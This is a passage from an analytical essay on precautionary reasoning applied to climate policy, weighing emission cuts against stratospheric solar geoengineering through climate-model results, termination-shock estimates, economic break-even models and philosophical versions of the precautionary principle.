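Despite these objections, a weaker claim is defensible. If a reduction and an untested offset have the same expected effect, the reduction usually leaves less uncertainty about the result, and it also lessens harms that the offset was not designed to cancel. This holds if the system has not crossed a threshold beyond which the reduction can't bring it back, and if the change is slow enough for the system to adjust. The reduction also must not remove another influence that was hiding part of the problem, unless people can allow for its loss.

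The claim compares two actions that are both available. It supports cutting carbon dioxide emissions now, since nobody has to offset or remove carbon dioxide that was never emitted. It does not show that offsetting the carbon dioxide already in the air would be worse than doing nothing about it. In the first example, the offset was far riskier than halving F, but it still cut the chance of serious harm from 84 to 21 percent. Whether a real offset would do as well depends on its side effects and on what would happen if it stopped.

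## The climate case: cutting emissions or reflecting sunlight

The most studied form of solar geoengineering would put reflecting particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 17 kilometres up. It could cool the planet within a few years, which emission cuts cannot do. But nobody has combined decades of such cooling with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, so the five-premise argument against untested offsets applies. How strongly it applies depends on how much scientists can learn from models, volcanic eruptions and small trials.

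### How the particles cool the planet

Most proposals for reflecting sunlight imitate volcanic eruptions. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, describe how aircraft would release sulphur dioxide at a height of about 20 kilometres. The gas would turn into droplets of sulphuric acid over about a month, and these droplets would scatter sunlight. Reflecting roughly 1 percent of incoming sunlight back to space would cool the planet substantially.

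Sulphate droplets last more than a year and a half at 20 kilometres, compared with days for sulphur pollution near the ground, so the same cooling takes about a hundredth of the sulphur at that height. The droplets still fall out far sooner than carbon dioxide leaves the air, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them until carbon dioxide levels had fallen, which could take a century or more.

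No existing aircraft can carry large loads that high, though Parson and Keith are confident that manufacturers could build one. They think suppliers could deliver a forcing of −0.2 watts per square metre by 2040 for at most $15 billion a year, which would roughly halve the heating up to that date. Stronger cooling would require disproportionately more sulphur, because the droplets clump together at high injection rates and reflect less sunlight for their weight.

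### Quadrupled carbon dioxide under a dimmer sun

The standard test of climate models is deliberately extreme. Modellers start from the pre-industrial climate, abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide and dim the sun until the energy entering and leaving the planet balances again. *Comparing different generations of idealized solar geoengineering simulations* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2021) compares the results of 13 older models and seven newer ones, all run for the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project.

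The average dimming required was 4.14 percent in both groups, even though the newer models warm more when carbon dioxide is quadrupled without dimming. One would expect this if feedbacks amplify warming and cooling in the same proportion.

Some of the agreement arises because the modellers chose the amount of dimming separately for each model, from 3.2 to 5 percent. Dimming by the average amount would leave about 17 percent of the forcing in place if the planet needed 5 percent, and would overshoot by 29 percent if it needed 3.2 percent.

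In both groups of models, dimming sunlight enough to balance the planet as a whole still leaves the tropics cooler than before industrialisation and the poles warmer. In the project's first results, from 12 models in 2013, the differences were about 0.3°C in the tropics and 0.8°C at the poles. The usual explanation is that dimming acts most strongly where sunlight is strongest, while carbon dioxide acts everywhere. *Conducting more inclusive solar geoengineering research* (2021) treats this explanation as mistaken but the pattern as robust, so models can produce the same result before scientists agree on its cause.

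Global rainfall also fell, by about 4.5 percent in the 2013 results. Condensing water vapour heats the air, so the rate at which the air can lose heat limits rainfall. Carbon dioxide slows that loss. Without dimming, warming more than compensates, and rainfall in the same models rose by about 6.9 percent. Dimming removes the warming but not the direct effect of carbon dioxide on heat loss. If rainfall changes in proportion to the dimming, about 60 percent of the full dimming would leave global rainfall unchanged, but 40 percent of the warming would remain.

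More recent studies therefore simulate a weaker intervention, in which particles cancel at most half of a moderate warming and cool both hemispheres equally. Parson and Keith report that the intervention reduced extreme heat, extreme rainfall, tropical storms and sea-level rise in these simulations. It moved temperature or rainfall further from pre-industrial conditions on less than 0.5 percent of the Earth's surface, and water availability on less than 2 percent. By one estimate, it would prevent about 100 times more deaths from heat than it would cause through air pollution and ozone loss.

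These figures depend on the particles being spread evenly. Particles concentrated in one hemisphere would shift the belt of heavy rain near the equator, with severe consequences for the people who depend on that rain.

### Where the models differ

Dimming the sun in a model only roughly approximates the effect of adding particles. Sulphuric acid droplets reflect light but also absorb some heat, which warms the stratosphere and changes the winds and ozone chemistry. Models that simulate the droplets have to represent all these effects, and they disagree with one another more than models that only dim the sun.

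Much of the disagreement between models starts with particle size. Large droplets fall faster and reflect less light for their weight than small ones. Modellers have to use approximate formulas for how droplets form and merge, and these formulas differ. The models also simulate the movement of air through the stratosphere differently, which affects where the particles end up. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, trace much of the spread in projected rainfall, ozone and stratospheric heating to such causes. Meier and Traeger (2023), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, report that when models inject 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year, the strength of the cooling varies by about 40 percent either side of the average.

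Even in the simpler dimming experiment, two of the seven newer models stood out from the rest in how evaporation and rainfall responded. Kravitz and colleagues declined to call them wrong because no one has observations of such an experiment to check any of the models against.

Two influences together may also have effects that neither has alone, like the extra term cFG in the earlier example. *Can we use linear response theory to assess geoengineering strategies?* (2018) reports that in one climate model with dimmed sunlight, the equator dried less when carbon dioxide doubled than when it rose by a factor of only 1.4. This may mean that the effects of carbon dioxide and dimming do not simply add up, though the dimming may also have been slightly miscalculated.

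In simulations by Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2020), dimming the sun did not stop rising carbon dioxide from breaking up the low, flat clouds that cover large areas of the subtropical oceans and reflect much sunlight. These clouds persist because their tops lose heat to space, which stirs the air beneath and draws up moisture from the sea. Carbon dioxide weakens this heat loss, and dimming the sun does not restore it. The simulated clouds gradually thinned and then broke up when carbon dioxide passed about 1,700 parts per million, and the planet warmed by about 5°C.

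That concentration is four times today's, so the result has little bearing on a modest programme lasting a few decades. The simulations also modelled a small patch of cloud in detail but the rest of the climate very simply, so the threshold could be well above or below 1,700. The mechanism is still a good reason not to let carbon dioxide rise indefinitely while using particles to reflect sunlight. Global climate models do not resolve these clouds, so agreement among them would not rule out such a threshold.

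### What volcanoes can test

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put between 15 and 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree over the following year or so. The eruption showed clearly that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the surface. It also let scientists check how their models simulate the spread of the particles, the fast response of temperature and the loss of ozone.

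An eruption releases its particles all at once, though, while geoengineering would supply them continuously. As a rough calculation, suppose that half the remaining particles fall out each year, and that the surface closes half the remaining gap to its new equilibrium temperature every three years. The eruption would then cool the surface at most about a fifth as much as the same quantity of particles would if aircraft maintained it, because most of the eruption's particles fall out before the surface has had time to respond.

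The particles would also differ. After an eruption, the gas enters fairly clean air and forms new droplets, but with steady injection, much of it would condense on existing droplets and make them larger. The stratosphere would also stay warm for decades, long enough for winds, rainfall and the deep ocean to adjust. Pinatubo therefore provides a test of the models for the material, the height and roughly the amount, but not for the duration.

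Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, add that engineers would try to produce the cooling without copying the volcano, and might choose another material. Calcium carbonate or alumina would heat the stratosphere less than sulphuric acid does, but no eruption has tested them there at that scale.

Parson and Keith are more reassured by the evidence as a whole. Funding for solar geoengineering research totalled only about $95 million between 2008 and 2021, but researchers can draw on work in much larger fields. Scientists have published over 2,500 papers on stratospheric particles since 1961, chemists have measured many of the relevant reactions in laboratories, and sceptical colleagues have had decades to look for a fatal flaw. This is a fair argument for trusting the basic prediction of cooling. It is weaker for regional rainfall, where the models give different results, and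 Parson and Keith admit that they can't rule out a serious error. In their example, a policymaker expects a programme to reduce droughts in Africa by 30 percent. If the true reduction is 20 percent, the decision would be the same, but if droughts increase by 30 percent, the programme does grave harm.

### Field trials

Small outdoor experiments could fill some of the gaps. O'Loughlin and Visioni propose judging each one by how likely scientists are to be wrong about the process it would test and how much harm that mistake would do. They also ask whether the experiment is rigorous, safe and open to the public, and whether modellers would use the result.

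One of their hypothetical trials would release a tonne of sulphur dioxide from an aircraft in the polar stratosphere, in three ways, to see how the plume spreads and mixes. Another would measure how a material such as calcium carbonate reacts with the gases that control ozone. A third would drop sulphate particles into low clouds, and they rank it low because it would change the overall picture little. The amounts are tiny. In 2014 an Icelandic volcano took only a few hours to emit more than 100 times as much sulphur as the first trial would, though lower in the atmosphere.

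The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to such trials in a 2025 letter to *The Guardian* criticising a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They said the agency had not shown that trials could answer "any of the really important questions" about sustained global use. They also feared that even small trials would develop a technology that a reckless leader might deploy.

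The two sides largely agree on the first point. O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that small experiments cannot resolve most of the large-scale uncertainties, such as the effect on the monsoons. They argue that better measurements of particles would improve the models, and that the remaining uncertainties can be studied only with models. But the outcome also depends on how air circulates through the whole stratosphere, which a plume a few kilometres long cannot test. Trials would therefore extend the range of conditions in which some components have been tested, but the complete system would still be outside that range. Mars Observer's engineers were in a similar position, with good records for the valves but none that covered 11 months in the cold. The second objection is about politics, and better science would not answer it.

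Some governments have restricted geoengineering without waiting for the argument over it to be settled. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Officials in California halted an experiment with sea-salt spray in 2024 after complaints that the researchers had not consulted local people. However, *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for a campaign against the technology, describes a massive increase in funding for stratospheric research.

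There are few international rules on reflecting sunlight. Parties to the UN biodiversity treaty agreed on a cautious, non-binding statement in 2010. Proposals for a UN assessment failed in 2019 and 2024. In 2023, the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent group of senior political figures, recommended that governments fund research and adopt a moratorium on large-scale use. A group of academics had called in 2022 for a stricter agreement that would also end public funding and ban all outdoor experiments.

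### If the cooling stopped

Carbon dioxide would continue to exert its full forcing while the particles masked the warming. If aircraft stopped releasing particles, those already in the air would fall out within a few years, and the masked warming would appear much faster than it had built up. This rapid warming, called termination shock, resembles the warming from cleaner air but could be far larger.

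The rough calculation used for Pinatubo also gives an idea of how fast the surface would warm if the cooling were lost. Suppose that each watt per square metre of lost cooling warms the surface by half a degree over the first couple of decades, ignoring the slower warming of the deep ocean. A strong programme cancels 2 watts per square metre, more than half of today's forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases, and a weak one cancels 0.2.

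| Time since the last flight | Particles left | Warming, strong programme | Warming, weak programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 0.02°C | 0.002°C |
| 1 year | 50% | 0.06°C | 0.006°C |
| 2 years | 25% | 0.18°C | 0.02°C |
| 5 years | 3% | 0.54°C | 0.05°C |
| 10 years | less than 1% | 0.85°C | 0.09°C |

If the strong programme ended, the planet would warm over the first five years at more than 1°C a decade, about four times the recent rate. Full climate models give even higher rates for extreme cases. Matthews and Caldeira (2007) simulated the end of a programme that had cancelled all the warming from rising carbon dioxide, and found warming rates up to 20 times the then-current rate. Such rapid warming would give ecosystems and farmers little time to adapt.

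The usual reply to this worry is that almost nothing happens in the first several months after flights stop, as the table also shows, so anyone with suitable aircraft could take over. Tang and Kemp call this period buffering, and accept that resuming flights within it would prevent the shock. A weak programme could stop permanently and add less than 0.1°C of warming in a decade. Termination shock therefore requires a strong programme, a long interruption and nobody able or willing to restart it. Governments could reduce the danger further by keeping spare aircraft in several countries and phasing a programme out slowly.

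However, the conditions for a long interruption are most likely to occur together during another disaster. Tang and Kemp consider nuclear war, pandemics and a solar storm like that of 1859, which might disable electrical equipment for months or even years. Survivors would then face rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it. The chance of this happening in any one year is small, but it would add up over a programme that lasted a century.

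Emission cuts have this weakness to a lesser degree. If a war or a change of government ended them, emissions would rise again, but the air would still contain less carbon dioxide than if the cuts had never been made.

### Acting quickly and starting small

The case for solar geoengineering rests partly on the same uncertainty that makes people wary of it. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide, or an ice sheet begins to collapse, even very rapid emission cuts will mostly prevent further warming, whereas reflective particles could lower the temperature within a few years. The particles would therefore be a kind of insurance, which people would use most if warming turned out to be severe.

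Operators can also adjust the dose. In the earlier example, the offset left more uncertainty than halving the forcing because its operators chose G once, without knowing a or b. If they can observe the results and find that the warming per unit of forcing is 1.0 instead of 0.8, they can raise G from 2 to 3 and still hold the rise at 1.6. Operators who can correct the dose don't need to predict the response accurately, and a programme that begins small and grows slowly never moves far beyond the conditions already observed.

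The difficulty is that observing the effects takes a long time. A first step of 0.2 watts per square metre would cool the planet by about 0.1°C, roughly as much as the average temperature varies naturally from one year to the next. If the years varied independently, scientists could just about detect the cooling by comparing the ten years before the start with the ten years after. In practice, warm and cool years tend to cluster and greenhouse warming continues, so they would need longer. Rainfall in a single region varies far more than global temperature, so they might wait several decades to learn whether the particles had changed it.

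A small start is safe largely because its effects are small, but scientists can learn little from such small effects. Increasing the dose every few years would mean taking each step before the results of the last were clear. Meier and Traeger mention work by Kelly and colleagues which found that geoengineering also slows learning about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, because there is less warming to observe.

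Scientists could use satellites to measure much sooner, within months, how large the particles were, how they had spread and how much light they reflected. Adjusting the dose would therefore protect well against errors in the strength of the cooling, but poorly against harm to a region's rainfall. It would also not reveal a threshold above the dose already reached.

### Weighing it against emission cuts

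Economists have tried to put these considerations into one calculation. The results depend heavily on which choices the model allows.

Goes, Tuana and Keller (2011) compared two policies. In one, the world cuts emissions in the most economical way, starting with a 25 percent cut by 2015. In the other, it never cuts them, and reflects enough sunlight to cancel the whole forcing. The second policy has a probability p of ending abruptly after 50 years, and society can then do nothing about the warming. The two policies are equally good when

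p = (C − E)/(C − S)

where C is the value of geoengineering that continues, E is the value of emission cuts and S is the value of geoengineering that stops. Averaged over 6,300 combinations of climate sensitivity, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, the break-even probability was only about 0.15, even if the particles did no harm of their own. With side effects worth more than about 0.75 percent of world output, geoengineering lost even if it was certain to continue. (This figure is for a programme large enough to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide.)

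Bickel and Agrawal (2011), in *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, reproduced this result and then changed one assumption, allowing society to begin the emission cuts it had avoided if geoengineering stopped in 2065. This raised the break-even probability from 0.15 to 0.89.

The jump can be illustrated with invented values of 100 for C and 85 for E. If S is 0, the break-even probability is 15/100, or 0.15. If late emission cuts raise S to 83, it becomes 15/17, or about 0.88. The probability rises this far only if S is almost as high as E. The model therefore implies that starting emission cuts 50 years late is only slightly worse than starting at once. That would be hard to believe of a climate with thresholds, which this model does not include.

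Bickel and Agrawal's other change is more persuasive. Because geoengineering does not have to replace emission cuts, they tested adding a forcing of −1 watt per square metre to a policy of strong cuts. They found the addition worthwhile even if everyone knew it would be abandoned after 50 years, as long as its side effects cost less than 0.7 percent of world output. They also doubted that the world would make the cuts assumed in the original comparison, and the world did not make them. They did not argue for deployment, and nobody had measured the cost of the side effects.

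If people expect to have geoengineering later, how much less should they cut now? Suppose that the world must make 100 units of cuts over two periods, and that the cost in each period grows with the square of the cuts. In the second period, reflecting sunlight either works perfectly at no cost, with probability p, or fails completely. If the first-period cuts are x, the expected cost is

x² + (1 − p)(100 − x)²

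and the cheapest choice is x = 100(1 − p)/(2 − p). With no hope of geoengineering, x is 50. With a 50 percent chance of success it is 33, and with an 80 percent chance it is 17. Even odds of a perfect and free remedy thus justify reducing today's cuts by only a third, because a failure would force the world to make all the postponed cuts at once, when each additional unit costs more. The example is generous to geoengineering, since it leaves out side effects and the acidification of the oceans.

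In larger models, the best policy also replaces some of the emissions cuts with geoengineering, but not most of them. *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon* (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh, 2017) finds that the best policy cuts emissions by up to eight percentage points less than it would without geoengineering, and has a carbon price up to 15 percent lower.

Meier and Traeger found a larger effect on the carbon price. In their model, policymakers consider geoengineering in 2050, after 1.8°C of warming. They do not know how well the particles will cool the planet or how much harm they will do, but a decade of use resolves much of that uncertainty. The best initial programme injects about 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year, only slightly less than if there were no uncertainty. After the decade, there is a 25 percent chance that the programme will not be worth continuing,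 or just under 10 percent if climate damages are about twice as high. The prospect of using geoengineering lowers the best carbon price from $53 to $40 a tonne of carbon dioxide, or from $100 to $61 with the higher damages. If the programme then failed, the world would have cut its emissions too little.

The finding that a large trial is worthwhile depends on what the model assumes about harm. Meier and Traeger's best guess is that each million tonnes of sulphur costs 0.1 percent of world output, with a standard deviation half as large. They took this estimate from earlier assumptions that, as they acknowledge, have hardly any empirical basis. The model also assumes that only a few parameters are uncertain and that their probabilities are known beforehand, so it cannot account for an error in its own structure. Ten years may also be too short to learn about regional rainfall.

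In *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result. They found geoengineering beneficial only if the world also cuts emissions strongly, the risk of failure is extremely low and the programme ends gradually. Their model includes catastrophic damage and the possibility that a programme stops suddenly and permanently, and it treats rapid warming as more harmful than slow warming. In Meier and Traeger's model, damage depends on the temperature but not on how fast it changes, so the rapid warming after a sudden stop does no extra damage. This omission matters little for a ten-year trial, but it matters a great deal for a strong programme that has masked the warming from decades of emissions. Estrada and colleagues also point out that the governments most tempted by geoengineering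 would be those that had failed to cooperate on emissions, and a safe programme would need them to cooperate for much longer.

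## Whether uncertainty about a model strengthens the case for caution

Economists disagree about solar geoengineering partly because they assume different things about damage nobody has measured. Norman, Read and colleagues (2015), in *Climate models and precautionary measures*, try to avoid this problem by asking what climate policy would be right "if we had no reliable models". They answer that people should reduce carbon dioxide emissions whatever the models predict, and that doubts about the models strengthen the case for doing so.

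*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that nobody can know how wrong models of climate policy are, and that policymakers should not base decisions on them. It finds the economist Nicholas Stern's influential estimate of climate damage too uncertain to show whether action is urgent, but accepts that theory and observation give strong reasons to act.

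### The argument without models

The argument has four premises:

1. There is only one planet, so nobody can reverse a mistake that affects all of it.
2. A large change to the environment creates conditions for which there is no track record.
3. Harm grows faster than the dose, so large amounts of a pollutant are disproportionately dangerous.
4. Once someone has shown that a change is large enough to have an effect, anyone who denies that it is harmful has to prove it.

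These premises require some knowledge, though less than a climate model does. Radio transmitters have made the planet far brighter at some radio frequencies than it would naturally be, and hardly anyone wants to shut them down as a precaution. Carbon dioxide is different because physicists know that it traps heat, whereas radio waves of that strength do very little to the climate. Read makes a more moderate claim in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. He accepts that scientific theory can help to show that the possible harm is large, but thinks the decision to cut emissions does not need detailed predictions.

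The argument that uncertainty about climate models strengthens the case for cutting emissions is reasonable, since simple calculations of the planet's energy balance already give the direction and rough size of the warming. But without more detailed knowledge, we can't use the argument to decide how fast to cut emissions or how much to spend.

### Harm that grows faster than the dose

Taleb, Read and colleagues defend the third premise with everyday examples in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. A coffee cup survives many small tremors, but one large earthquake breaks it. If each tremor did damage in proportion to its strength, the small ones would already have destroyed the cup. They conclude that anything that has survived many small shocks must suffer disproportionately from large ones.

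If harm grows in this way, uncertainty makes the average harm worse. Suppose that damage is the square of the warming. A certain 3 degrees then costs 9, but an even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 degrees costs (2.25 + 20.25)/2, or 11.25, although the average warming is the same. In general,

average damage = (average warming)² + variance

and here the variance is 1.5², or 2.25.

Uncertainty about warming can raise the average damage without making emission cuts more valuable, because the cuts may leave the extra damage in place. Suppose damage equals the square of warming in degrees, and the cuts reduce average warming from 3 degrees to 2. Without uncertainty, they reduce damage from 9 to 4, a reduction of 5. Now suppose warming without the cuts is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, which makes the average damage 11.25. If the uncertainty is about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide,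 the cuts also narrow the range, leaving an even chance of 1 or 3 degrees. Average damage falls to 5, a reduction of 6.25, which is a quarter more than without uncertainty. But if the uncertainty comes from natural changes that emissions do not affect, the cuts leave an even chance of 0.5 or 3.5 degrees. Average damage then falls to 6.25, a reduction of 5, the same as without uncertainty.

Doubts about the climate's sensitivity therefore strengthen the case for cutting emissions, as long as the best estimate of the warming stays the same. Someone who distrusts climate models may instead think that they exaggerate. If the chances are even between no warming and 3 degrees, the average damage is half what a certain 3 degrees would cause. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that in their main graph they assume that only the uncertainty changes. Read notes that an unreliable model may be wrong in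 either direction, so anyone who says that the models exaggerate needs separate evidence, such as the ice-age test that CESM2 failed.

The result also depends on damage continuing to accelerate. A broken cup cannot break further, so the examples support the third premise only up to the breaking point. Suppose warming does no damage below 2 degrees and a fixed 10 units of damage above it. The expected damage is then 10 units if warming is certain to be 3 degrees, but only 5 if it is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, because it may stay below the threshold.

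For carbon dioxide, forcing rises with the logarithm of concentration, which works against the premise that each added unit does more harm than the last. If warming is proportional to forcing and damage is proportional to the square of warming, the premise holds only until the concentration reaches about 756 parts per million. It would therefore hold at today's concentration of 426 parts per million, but only if the assumption about damage is roughly right.

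### The risk of ruin

Taleb and colleagues base their main argument on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing all his money or a species going extinct. A small risk of ruin becomes large if people take it often enough. If each exposure carries an independent 1 percent risk, the probability of ruin over 100 exposures is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

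That conclusion is too strong for an action that people take only once, because the risk is then only 1 percent. The argument applies only when people repeat the action or follow a rule that covers many cases. A government that approved every project with a risk of 1 percent or less might approve a hundred of them, each on apparently reasonable grounds, and would then probably be ruined. This is a good reason for a strict approval rule, but it does not make any single project more dangerous.

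Repetition increases the risk only if each exposure brings a new chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the present concentration of carbon dioxide is already beyond a threshold. If the concentration stays the same for a hundred years, that chance remains 1 percent, because the threshold is either below the present level or it is not. The chance would reach 63 percent only if each year brought a new, independent 1 percent chance. Increasing the concentration every year brings new risk, since each increase might cross a threshold. A long programme of strong solar geoengineering also brings new risk each year, because a war could stop the flights that sustain it. If the chance of a disastrous interruption were one in 1,000 each year, it would be about 10 percent over a century.

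Taleb and colleagues have another argument, which does not depend on repeated exposure to the risk. They measure harm by its severity and duration, and because ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero therefore outweighs every finite benefit. But this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin exactly as bad as an even chance, since both have infinite expected harm. People choosing between options that all carry some risk of ruin have to compare the probabilities. If acting carries a 1 percent risk and not acting carries a 2 percent risk, acting is safer.

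Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But this treats the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk, which is the mistake Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument that a particle collider was safe.

Uncertainty does often raise the probability of ruin. Suppose that warming above 6 degrees would be ruinous, and that the possible values follow a bell curve:

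| Expected warming | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 6 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 84% |
| 7 | 2 | 69% |

Someone who expects 3 degrees of warming should think ruin much more likely as they become less sure of that estimate. A sceptic who expects 1.5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5, should give ruin the same probability as someone who expects 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. But if the expected warming is past the level that would cause ruin, more uncertainty makes ruin less likely.

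Taleb and colleagues stress that the effect of uncertainty depends on how common extreme outcomes are. If they are very rare, uncertainty might raise the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is still too small to matter. They think extremes are much more common when people change a closely connected system, because a failure in one part can spread to the rest, as it did in the financial crisis of 2008.

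### What precautionary principles require

The fourth premise, about the burden of proof, comes from the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious possible harm before anyone has proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the principle's appeal partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof until it was too late to prevent severe harm.

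The philosopher Neil Manson analysed these rules in 2002. As Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain, he found three parts in every version: the kind of damage that it covers, how much people must know about the cause, and a remedy. Versions also differ in who bears the burden of proof:

| Version | What triggers it | What it demands | Who bears the burden of proof |
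|---|---|---|---|
| UN World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Possible harm that people do not fully understand | Do not proceed | In effect, whoever wants to proceed |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection | Not stated |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | A threat of any harm to health or the environment | Take precautions | Whoever proposes the activity |
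| Taleb and colleagues, 2014 | A suspected risk of severe harm to the public as a whole | Do not act without near-certainty of safety | Whoever proposes the action |

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment, states that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against serious threats. Turner and Hartzell object that a company could take no precautions at all and still comply, as long as it did not give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks that even this weak version of the precautionary principle has consequences, because it rules out decision methods that uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot begin without numerical probabilities.

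The Wingspread Statement, written at a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, requires more, but Turner and Hartzell point out that it does not specify how much precaution is enough or who should pay for it. Requiring good evidence of a threat would make the rule more precise, but would also stop it from applying where the science is most uncertain.

When the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes an activity, they usually have to show that it is safe to an agreed standard, rather than prove its safety absolutely. This burden also gives manufacturers a reason to test their products, which they may prefer not to investigate if the products count as safe until someone proves otherwise.

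### The objection that it forbids everything

Manson mainly criticized a version of the precautionary principle that requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. The precautions might also lead to a catastrophe, so the rule would forbid them too. He compared this with a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. The wager says that people should believe in God in case unbelief leads to eternal punishment, and the objection is that, for all anyone knows, God might instead punish people who believe for that reason.

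In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein extends the objection to ordinary regulation. He argues that a strong version of the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk to health or the environment. It seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses from the status quo more than benefits they have never had, so a new medicine's side effects seem worse than the illness it would have prevented. They also tend to assume that nature is benign.

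One reply is that the precautionary principle applies only to severe and plausible dangers. Taleb and colleagues do not object to crossing the road, because an accident there kills individuals and does not spread to the rest of humanity. Read also excludes fanciful threats, such as a vengeful giant pumpkin, though he admits that telling them from realistic ones takes judgement. Defenders also say that Sunstein assumes acting and not acting are about equally dangerous, which was not true in many historical cases, such as asbestos.

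This answers the examples of the road and the pumpkin, but some choices have plausible dangers on both sides. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants. But one such crop, golden rice, supplies a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, so it could help people who lack that vitamin. Taleb and colleagues reply that there are simpler remedies, such as adding vitamins to food. This is a good reply only where someone will add them. Similarly, the case for cutting emissions instead of using solar geoengineering is good only if someone will make the cuts.

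### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, whose doubts about geoengineering came up earlier, proposed a narrower rule. It uses maximin, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. On its own, maximin can be absurdly cautious. It prefers an option worth 7 or 6 to one worth 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore uses it only when four conditions hold:

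- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
- People care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

These conditions block the objection that every conceivable catastrophe counts. Buying fire insurance meets them, for example, because the buyer pays a small premium to avoid a loss he could not bear. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, most other rules would lead to the same choice, so they do not show how to decide in harder cases.

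The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a harder case. A lake seems to be dying, and some scientists think that adding iron acetate would save it. Others think the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die regardless. The iron would certainly harm animals that drink the water, though less than the death of the lake would. The worst outcome is a dead lake with iron in it, so following maximin means leaving the lake untreated, and the lake dies if the treatment would have worked. Gardiner's conditions do not hold, because leaving the lake alone does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. Minimising regret would instead mean adding the iron.

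Decision-makers can also give bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the worst one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes ways to do this and argues that a dislike of risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

### Proportionality and consistency

Steel's own solution, proportionality, applies to more cases. He would match the strength of a precaution to how plausible and how severe the threat is. He makes this more exact with two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

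The consistency requirement addresses Sunstein's objection. Suppose a government wants to attack another country because that country might be preparing for war. The attack might also cause a terrible war, so a rule of acting on mere possibilities cannot justify it.

Setting a minimum standard of evidence is not enough, because the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm may also meet it. Steel therefore chooses a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule gives consistent advice. A low standard is preferable because a high one could let people use uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

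### Applying the principle to the climate

Taleb and colleagues oppose most attempts to prevent harm by adding another intervention, because its indirect effects may create the danger it was supposed to prevent. They prefer to remove the cause of the threat. Read rejects geoengineering on similar grounds. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty* also rejects it, but limits the veto to cases where viable alternatives exist. Hartzell-Nichols (2012) argues in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* that solar geoengineering cannot be an appropriate precaution against a climate catastrophe if it threatens to cause a catastrophe itself.

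*Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* points out that there are also precautionary arguments for reflecting sunlight. If the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide, emission cuts may come too late to prevent severe warming. Cuts alone do not clearly meet Gardiner's conditions, because they no longer guarantee an acceptable outcome. Geoengineering does not meet them either, because its worst outcome includes both severe warming and termination shock.

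Steel's consistency requirement separates the options a little better. One version of the precautionary principle requires protection against any severe worldwide harm for which scientists know a plausible mechanism. Greenhouse warming and termination shock after a strong geoengineering programme both qualify, so this version would recommend such a programme as protection against warming and also recommend against it. A weak programme might pass, because ending it suddenly would add less than 0.1°C in ten years, though it would also protect people less. Gradual emission cuts pass more easily, because they prevent much more warming than they expose by reducing the sulphur pollution that had hidden it.

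The argument about doses also has less force against a weak programme than a strong one. Taleb and colleagues say that small amounts of pollution do not call for the precautionary principle, and they recommend spreading human influence over many unrelated pollutants. That recommendation does not support offsetting carbon dioxide with reflective particles, because all the carbon dioxide would remain and the particles would add to the existing dose rather than replace part of it.

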